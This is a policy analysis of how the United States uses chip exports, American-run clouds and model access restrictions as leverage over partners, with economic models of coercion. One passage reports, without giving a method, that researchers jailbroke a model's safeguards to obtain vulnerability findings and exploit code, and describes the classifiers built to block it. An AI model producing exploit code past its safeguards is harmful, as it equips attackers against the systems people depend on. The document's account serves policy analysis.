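Monitoring also requires some cooperation from whoever runs the site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates cloud billing records as usable now and cites classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate evasion. Meters built into the chips would be harder to fool. The paper cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. If work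 began now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034, in time for Erdil's median forecast but not for Patel's. A companion paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), examines 20 ways of governing inference and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

This makes ownership the most useful thing to restrict. An American operator can see its customers' accounts, refuse suspicious work and stop a job. But it can miss a customer who uses an intermediary, and a host government could seize the building.

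### How much of the hedge survives

In a slow takeoff, the United States keeps nearly all the benefit of selling compute for inference, even if the buyer uses some of it for training. It still has the revenue and the customer. A partner that diverts part of an inference site to reinforcement learning might bring its model a few months closer to the frontier, but rivals would probably have matched that capability soon anyway. Some buyers want to adapt models to their own languages and industries, so a strict ban on training could lose sales without protecting much. The main loss comes from distillation, which lets competitors offer similar models sooner, although they still need chips to serve them.

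In a fast takeoff, the distinction between inference and training offers little protection. A foreign site could generate rollouts or run automated researchers during the months in which the leader hoped to pull ahead. In the invented payoff table, that might lower the hedge's payoff in a fast takeoff from 70 towards 40, a level at which one of the pure strategies is better whatever the odds. The age of exported chips is also less reassuring than it seemed. Somala estimates that the previous generation can deliver 60–70% of the current one's inference performance, so chips too slow for frontier pretraining can still produce useful rollouts.

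Even if chips sold for inference can be used for training, the United States keeps its advantage in total compute, pretraining and the strongest weights. A country with most of the world's chips can generate more rollouts than a partner with a few per cent of them, and it starts from a better model. Using inference chips for training can even help the United States, because American companies could generate rollouts at their foreign sites for a trainer at home. Under the Qatar agreement, American operators could in principle do this with as many as 200,000 chips. The other 100,000 would belong to Qatar's national company. Once those were installed, the US government could refuse to replace them but would have no sure way to keep them on inference for customers.

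## Tying partners to American-controlled clouds

A US-controlled cloud consists of data centres, in any country, run by a company headquartered in the United States and subject to US orders. Its appeal is that a partner country gets compute while the United States keeps some say over who uses it. For example, if an American company owned the 100,000 chips promised to Qatar's national company and rented out access to them, Washington could order the American company to drop a customer the US government no longer trusted.

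### What an operator can see and stop

Heim and Egan (2023) compared control over chips with control over clouds in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department. An exporter can check a chip's first buyer, but it usually can't see who uses the chip later or for what, and it can't take the chip back. A cloud provider keeps the chip and rents it out by the hour. Because it has to measure each customer's use for billing, it can tell who is renting enough compute for a frontier project. It can also demand proof of identity, refuse a customer, limit how much anyone rents, and stop the service at any time.

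An operator can tell from bills how much compute a customer used more easily than what it was used for, so it still might not know whether the chips were serving users or generating rollouts. Heim and Egan suggest that providers catch customers who split an order among several of them by comparing lists of large customers, using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names on more than one list.

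Chips are much harder to track once companies have sold them. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, that would be about a million chips, over three times Qatar's allocation. Part of the evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of that gap exists because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by their next stop. The figures also include ordinary servers. But servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost about $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is the price of an AI server.

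### The legal powers behind the switch

To turn off a private data centre, the US government needs legal power over the company that runs it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for chips, including many made abroad with American technology. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows a president to forbid American companies to deal with particular foreigners. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets investigators with a warrant obtain data that an American provider stores abroad.

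None of these laws clearly made renting out a chip an export. The law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to January 2009. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, advised that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia.

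Congress may close the gap. The House of Representatives passed a bill on January 12, 2026 that would let the bureau regulate remote access itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expects the bill to bring stricter identity checks on cloud customers. The bill was still pending in early December. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that lawmakers were meanwhile trying to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill.

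### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a government can gain power from a network that private companies built for profit. Many networks grow around a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money after the September 11 attacks, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

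This power depends on three conditions. A few hubs must carry most of the traffic and be hard to avoid, the state must have jurisdiction over them, and its laws and agencies must be able to use that jurisdiction. The United States clearly has jurisdiction over its own cloud companies, but the 2009 opinion shows that its laws and agencies have been only partly able to use it.

Three American companies receive most of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. Synergy Research Group put the shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about 29%, 20% and 13% in the third quarter of 2025. These figures include spending on storage and ordinary servers, so they are only a rough guide to AI compute.

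In South-East Asia, by contrast, American clouds are not yet the hub. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, finds that 84% of the region's data centres are colocation sites, whose owners rent space to other companies. She estimates that 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese.

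Clouds are also easier to leave than SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a company training a model can use any data centre with enough good chips, regardless of which cloud its suppliers and customers use. The chips are harder to replace. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of two leading Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, at 55% to 75% below that of Nvidia's H100. A developer would need between 2.2 and four of them to match each H100, plus extra electricity and networking. So although clouds give the United States a good view of what customers do, its strongest means of cutting them off is still the supply of chips.

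### The November 2026 rule

The regulation that formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026 uses chip export controls to influence whom foreign clouds serve. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers compute for foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Officials review applications case by case.

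If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator must get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Centres already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one "or face future export restrictions". The bureau threatens to restrict future shipments because it has no practical way to retrieve the chips already installed.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's rating is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a rating of about 15,830 and puts the limit at 758 H100s. Nvidia's newer GB300 has a rating about 3.8 times as high, so the limit is about 200 of those chips, or fewer than three of the 72-chip racks in which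 Nvidia sells them.

The limit of 758 H100s is very little compute by frontier standards. At 40% utilization, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training at which Heim and Egan wanted customer checks to begin. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer acquire more than twice as many chips without a licence. Such a low limit makes little sense if the aim is only to restrict pretraining, but the bureau also wants to restrict running advanced models, and a few hundred chips can serve a capable model to many users.

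Heim and Egan advised against broad limits of this kind in 2023. They thought the United States should identify large customers, exclude the dangerous ones, and keep a wider ban in reserve, because a cloud provider can apply one quickly. They warned that a blanket ban would send customers to less regulated countries and give China more reason to build its own chips. American models have since become far more capable, which strengthens the case for restriction, but both side effects remain likely.

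There are also several ways around the rule. The limit applies to one data centre or a group of "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese developer might rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites. It would struggle to pretrain a model on those 14,000 chips, but it could use them for rollouts. Lawyers will probably argue over whether sites that receive weights from the same trainer are linked.

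Recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users of shops and social media, need no licence. ByteDance could therefore keep running TikTok's recommendations on American chips in Malaysia, and someone would have to check that the chips were used for nothing else. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Export rules apply to chips that leave the country, so new powers over remote access would have to cover those that stay.

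### An advantage for American clouds

The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers will be, unless the company receiving them is headquartered in the United States or has an American parent. Exporters must report the exempt shipments, and they must do so monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

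Suppose a Singaporean company and Microsoft each want 10,000 Nvidia chips for a site in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data centre industry, and both plan to serve only Malaysian hospitals and banks. The Singaporean company's supplier must apply for a licence, wait, and risk a refusal, while Microsoft's supplier can ship at once. The difference will matter to lenders and to customers who need compute by a certain date. A Japanese or European cloud company is in the same position as the Singaporean one, even though its government is a US ally.

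The exclusion does not free American companies from the limit on Chinese customers. If Microsoft provided ByteDance with more than 12,000,000 units of compute in Johor for language models, it would need a licence like any other company. An American investment fund that owns a colocation building gains little from the exclusion, because it depends on which company receives the chips. According to Garcia Herrero, American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data centre operators, and all of these firms are considering selling.

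Officials did not present this advantage as an aim. The bureau justified the five-country licence by "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and an American parent company does make diversion easier to investigate and punish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), adds that the United States is committed to spreading American technology worldwide, but it doesn't connect this goal with the exclusion. Even so, the effect is what a government trying to tie partners to American clouds would want. For those five countries, the bureau could have offered the exclusion to any operator that passed a security inspection, which would have addressed diversion without favouring American-owned operators.

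### The first weeks in South-East Asia

Governments and companies reacted quickly. On November 18, the day before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister told data centres that they should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). On November 24, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related entities. Malaysia then instructed operators not to host or serve any of the seven (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026).

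Malaysia has a lot to lose, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but hadn't left. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never be built, though he added that operators had been reserving electricity for demand they only hoped for. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for some projects.

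China would lose compute too. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate that Chinese companies rent 23% of their computing power abroad in 2026, about two thirds of it in South-East Asia, so the region supplies roughly 15% of China's total. Losing all of that would slow Chinese laboratories but leave them with most of their computing power.

These reactions are good evidence that the United States can influence a partner through chips and the threat of blacklisting. They are much weaker evidence about clouds, because American companies don't yet run most of the region's AI compute. Garcia Herrero suggests watching whether American companies take over the space that Chinese tenants leave. If they do, Washington will be able to observe Malaysian customers and cut them off, and it could use that power in disputes that have nothing to do with China. The rule could change before that happens. The bureau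 is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and the trade truce between the United States and China ends on January 10.

### When leverage is worth having

A threat to cut off a service works only for as long as the customer would need to replace it. A company that only sends requests to a model can switch to another in days if a good enough one exists. The supplier can end access just as quickly, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Moving a large organisation's data and software takes longer. The European Union's Data Act allows up to two months' notice and then 30 days for the move, or up to seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible. Replacing the cloud itself, with new buildings, power and chips, can take years.

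A fast takeoff makes those months without access more damaging, just as it makes a lead more valuable. After six months, a customer might be years behind, and nobody else might offer a comparable service. Control over clouds therefore gives the most leverage in a fast takeoff. In a slow one, a cut-off is mainly an expensive nuisance, and the seller may lose the customer for good.

The timeline matters because partners can replace American clouds if they have enough time. Suppose a partner decides in 2027 to build its own cloud and needs five years. American leverage would last until 2032, long enough for Patel's forecast but ending eight years before Erdil's median. Partners that fear a cut-off have already started sovereign cloud programmes. A government that expects a late takeoff should be especially reluctant to threaten a partner over an ordinary trade dispute, since the threat would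 push the partner to leave sooner and use up leverage long before it was most valuable.

Renting also changes the earlier calculation about whether to export chips now or wait. Suppose buyers dislike being dependent, so renting chips out earns 8 points immediately and 4 more in a slow takeoff, compared with 10 and 5 for selling them. In a fast takeoff, shutting off the service limits the loss to 5 points instead of 50. If *q* is the chance of a fast takeoff, renting is worth 12 − 9*q*, compared with 15 − 55*q* for selling. Renting is better once *q* exceeds about 6.5%. At 20%, it is worth 10.2 points, compared with 4 for selling and 8.8 for waiting.

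This result assumes that the shut-off works. If the host government seized the building and kept the chips running, the loss in a fast takeoff could be the full 50 points. With a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, renting is better than waiting only if the chance of a successful seizure is below about 16%, and better than selling if it is below 69%. A rented data centre in a country that might seize it is therefore still safer than a sold one, but the United States might do better to keep the chips at home until it knows more.

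## Keeping the power to withhold the best models

A government can also control access to the model itself, wherever the chips are. Most customers use the strongest American models over the internet, on servers that the developer or its cloud partners run, so the developer can cut off everyone within hours. Anthropic did this in June 2026 after an order from the US Commerce Department. The controls lasted 18 days and are the clearest evidence so far of what this power can achieve and what its drawbacks are.

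### Four ways to withhold a model

A developer can withhold a model completely by keeping it for its own use. It can instead delay the release while officials test the model or software makers fix the flaws the model has found in their products. It can also release the model only to chosen partners, such as banks and power companies that need to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do. After a general release, it can still cut off existing users.

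The practice of holding AI models back dates to at least 2019. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages that year because it worried about disinformation. In 2026 the US government began to take part in these decisions.

A developer can release a withheld model later, but it can withdraw a released model only while it and its cloud partners have the only copies. It loses that option if it publishes the weights or someone steals them. Withdrawing a model also does more damage than delaying its release, because customers have already built it into their work.

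### The June 2026 controls

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with officials. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

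A week later, on June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic was therefore already withholding one capability while selling the rest of the model.

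Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) recounts. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

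Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said the controls followed within two hours of that refusal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

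Anthropic then ran tests, which it describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But four House members from both parties had already asked Lutnick, in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), whether unrestricted models had the same capability.

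On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government more early access to future models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. The order therefore worked better as pressure on Anthropic than as a way to keep the model from foreign nationals, who regained the access it had taken away.

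### What an "is informed" letter can control

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The Commerce Department can send one without publishing a rule or inviting comments, and it takes effect at once. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

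The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The other is a clause of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The regulation is a strange basis for a worldwide ban, because the letter treated a Canadian user the same as a Russian one.

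It is also unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities. The first is the model's weights, which fit export law best. But users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. The second is individual answers, which might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a regulated item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Anthropic, however, understood the order to cover any use of the models, not just such answers. The third is remote use of the models, but the department had advised since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export.

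The department could argue that giving customers access to a model amounts to handing it over, because they can distil it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under export rules, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On June 23, an American company with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the order, and the suit was still pending when the department lifted the controls.

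### From one order to regular review

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that such requests are voluntary in name only. In Conner's view, no single step creates a licensing system, but a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic can hardly ignore officials' requests.

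The administration finished the executive order's review framework in early August but did not publish it. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). This exemption is odd if the government wants to keep the power to withhold models, because it can stop an open-weight model only before release. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

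The last of these questions had already caused trouble. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies". Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration had reversed the request by October 11. Reviewing a model at home first gives the United States time to secure its own systems, but it also delays outside testers who might have found another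 jailbreak.

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first full meeting in October. According to Stan, Michael is one of its vice chairs and is responsible for the government's relationship with the AI companies and for how those companies report incidents. The task force may make reviews more regular, but it can't supply the legal authority that the June letter seemed to lack.

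### Sharing a finding without the method

Developers can also withhold what a model has discovered. Executive Order 14409 told agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to check newly found software vulnerabilities and decide which to patch first. Anthropic has promised to take part. The United States could similarly share findings with an ally. For example, if an unreleased model found a weakness in widely used encryption, American officials could tell Britain which algorithm to replace but keep the method of attack secret.

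Such a warning would give the partner much of the model's defensive benefit without access to the model. It would also depend on trust, since the partner, with only the warning, would have to rely on the sender's judgement of how urgent it is.

The secret might not last long, because another laboratory could probably find the same weakness once it had a comparable model. The partner would have only about the length of the catch-up lag to replace its encryption, which might not be enough time for large organisations.

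### The dispute over the power

The government has reason to keep some power to withhold the best models, whether or not Lutnick used that power well. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. If that happened to a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, a government would want to stop access the same day. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to preserve the government's options. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless gives the government's legal case, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

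Several critics accept the power but object to how the government used it. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the department for acting after the launch, without formal tests or agreed thresholds, and against a company already in conflict with the administration. Conner fears that secret rules would allow favouritism. For example, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Conner thinks the president may need a clear, temporary power to restrict models, but wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts.

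Michael's defence of the order makes this worry more serious, because he agreed that export controls are an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. A government that uses export controls both to contain dangerous models and to discipline uncooperative companies will find it harder to convince anyone that a particular model is dangerous.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects, more basically, that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The June shutdown suggests that models on a few companies' servers have one, since Anthropic had disabled both models by midnight. The objection is much stronger for published or stolen weights. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. An interruption of less than three weeks is too short to show whether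 that would happen, though repeated interruptions might show it.

### What makes the power usable

A court could suspend an order with doubtful legal authority just when the government needs it. The remote access bill that the House passed in January would settle only part of the problem, because lawyers also dispute whether export law covers a model, as distinct from its weights. The European Union's AI Act gives officials published powers to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, which RUSI contrasts with the secret American threshold. A statute could also set out who decides, on what evidence, and how a developer gets a restriction lifted.

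The government also needs a way to exclude some users while still serving the rest. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains why nationality is hard to check. Many requests come from a customer's software or from an autonomous agent, without anyone logging in to the AI company's site, and the customer's staff may include foreign nationals. The June 26 exemption avoided this problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. Checking organisations is less precise than checking passports, but a developer could do it in advance and keep serving hospitals and allied governments during a crisis.

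A cut-off also works only if the model's weights are secure. If a spy has already copied them, shutting down the service takes the model away from honest users, including people who defend networks, while the thief can keep using it. Strong protection against theft therefore has to be in place before the government needs to withhold a model.

Even a lawful, well-targeted cut-off achieves little if users can switch to something nearly as good. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on that criterion, based on Anthropic's tests. Before restricting any model, a government could likewise check how much it adds to what users can do with other tools.

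### When withholding pays

The value of withholding a model depends on how long a rival needs to catch up. Suppose a country that withholds one gains *b* points a month until a rival has an equal model, and loses *c* points every month through lost sales and lost use at home. If a rival catches up after *L* months, withholding for *d* months is worth *b* × min(*d*, *L*) − *c* × *d*. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *d* = 6, the country gains 12 points if the rival needs at least six months, breaks even if it needs two, and loses 3 points if it needs only one.

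A faster takeoff increases both the possible gain and the possible loss from withholding a model. Suppose AI speeds up the leader's research tenfold, and the gain and loss both grow in proportion. The same six months would then gain 120 points against a slow follower and lose 30 against a quick one. So the power to withhold is most valuable when copying is hard and takeoff is fast. If copying is easy, a fast takeoff only makes a mistaken use of the power more damaging.

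Better user checks help in every case because they let Americans and trusted partners keep working. If they reduced *c* to 0.25, the country would break even when *L* was half a month. Withholding can also lengthen *L*, since a rival needs to query a model to distil it. But each cut-off gives foreign customers another reason to find a substitute.

Most recent estimates put followers four to eight months behind, which is above the break-even point in this example. Withholding a model for longer than the lag would add losses but no further benefit. For the abilities in the Amazon report, Anthropic's tests imply that *L* was zero, so cutting off access to them could bring no benefit at any takeoff speed.

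In a fast takeoff, the current rules might miss the most important models. The government gets 30 days of access before a planned release to partners, so the rule doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. That model could be doing most of the work that puts the company ahead. An export order like the one in June would bar only the company's foreign employees from using it.

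## How partners respond to dependence

The more customers expect Washington to use its power over cloud services and AI models, the more they will pay for an alternative. Some buyers of American nuclear fuel did this during the Cold War. If the United States wins a concession with a threat this year, it may therefore have less leverage a few years later.

### A model of coercion and escape

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) turn this reasoning into an economic model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. Their main example is finance, because banks almost everywhere depend on payment systems that the United States controls. They also mention information technology as an industry with similar economies of scale.

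The model has one dominant supplier, the hegemon, and many other countries. Each government first sets policy for its own firms, for instance by subsidising a domestic alternative or restricting the foreign service. The hegemon then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer: pay up or make some other concession, or lose access. A firm accepts only if

*V* − *T* ≥ *F*

where *V* is what it earns with access, *T* is the cost of the hegemon's demands, and *F* is what it would earn if the hegemon cut it off. The hegemon raises *T* until the two sides are equal, so it takes *V* − *F*. That gap is its power. The firm keeps only *F*, however good the hegemon's service is.

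A government that foresees this will try to raise *F*, even if *V* falls. Economies of scale make the choice harder, because the domestic alternative improves as more domestic firms use it, and each firm that uses the foreign service makes the fallback a little worse. In the simplest version of the model, each government does best by subsidising the domestic alternative and blocking the hegemon's service completely. The hegemon then has no power left, and everyone loses the benefits of a shared system. Clayton and colleagues show that all the countries would be better off without a hegemon, even if each still acted only in its own interest.

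To apply this to AI, suppose a partner gets 100 points of benefit a year from American AI and would get 40 if Washington cut it off. Maintaining an alternative would use up 10 points a year and raise the 40 to 60, or to 70 if the partner banned American AI and all its firms used the alternative.

| Partner's choice | Value of AI in use | Fallback | Cost of alternative | Supplier takes | Partner keeps |
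|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay dependent | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Build, but keep using American AI | 100 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Leave American AI | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Stay, with demands capped at 30% of the value | 100 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

Without the cap, the partner does best by leaving, even though that reduces the two sides' combined total from 100 points to 60. With the cap, the partner stays, and the supplier gets 30 points a year instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove more generally, for their basic model, that a hegemon does better by committing to take a small enough share than by making no commitment. They see international organisations such as the World Trade Organization partly as rules that preserve a dominant country's power by restraining it.

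The partner will stay only if it has enough confidence in the supplier's promise to respect the cap. If it assigns probability *c* to the supplier keeping that promise, staying is worth 70*c* + 40(1 − *c*), which is better than leaving only when *c* is above two thirds.

Partners can also gain a lot of security without leaving, because the hegemon's power rises steeply as its share of supply approaches 100%. If it supplies a share *ω* of a country's imports of a service and withholds them, the effective price of those imports rises by a factor of [1/(1 − *ω*)] raised to the power 1/(*σ* − 1), where *σ* measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers. Clayton and colleagues set *σ* at 1.78 for finance. At that value, the price rises about 19-fold if the hegemon's share is 90% and about eightfold if it is 80%. Their full formula also accounts for buyers switching to domestic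 suppliers. Using their figures for finance, the drop from 90% to 80% removes about a third of the hegemon's power from that industry.

Nobody has a good estimate of *σ* for AI, and it probably varies by task. A company can easily move routine writing from one model to another. With *σ* at 6, the value the economists use for goods, losing a supplier with a 90% share raises the price by only about 60%. A bank that needs the best available model to find flaws in its software has few substitutes, so American leverage should be much greater there.

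### What changed after June 2026

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries had been using Anthropic's model to test for vulnerabilities and had to stop at once. The episode shows how partners react to learning that their access can end overnight, but it doesn't test whether coercion works, because the US demanded nothing from its allies.

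Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney responded within two days. Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, quote him as saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong to accept the situation rather than "build out and diversify". The Canadian government had gained access to Mythos only that month, according to Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*. At the G7 summit in Evian, French President Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" and promised French AI companies more money (Newsday, 2026).

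Much of what followed the order had begun before it. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* describes rumours of an American "kill switch" for F-35 fighter jets, which spread in Europe after the United States interrupted intelligence and weapons for Ukraine. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, adds the case of Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, who reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email after American sanctions. The European Commission had presented its technology sovereignty package in early June, before the order.

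| Partner | Before the cut-off | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €20 billion plan for AI "gigafactories" (2025); sovereignty package (June 2026) | Asked Washington to guarantee access; France promised more funding |
| UK | Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million (2025) | Took part in G7 talks on access for trusted partners |
| Canada | C$2 billion plan for domestic compute (2024) | Carney called for more suppliers; closer partnership with the EU |
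| India | IndiaAI Mission, about $1.25 billion (2024) | Debated a $5 billion sovereign AI fund |
| Japan | ¥10 trillion of support for chips and AI by 2030 (2024) | Took part in the G7 talks; Sakana AI marketed an alternative |

The right-hand column contains speeches, requests, a debate and an advertisement, but no case of a government moving a purchase away from an American supplier. The News International mentions that Germany's armed forces rejected contracts with the American company Palantir, but they objected over control of data. Qatar signed its American chip deal five months after the order. Private customers may have moved more, but The Next Web's *A Tokyo startup and a Beijing security firm just launched AI tools* (2026) notes that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its revenue comes from Asian companies.

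Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Center for European Policy Analysis), thinks Europe's fears are overblown. He sees the June order as a hasty response to a jailbreak and points out that the White House could coerce its allies without shutting down a profitable American company.

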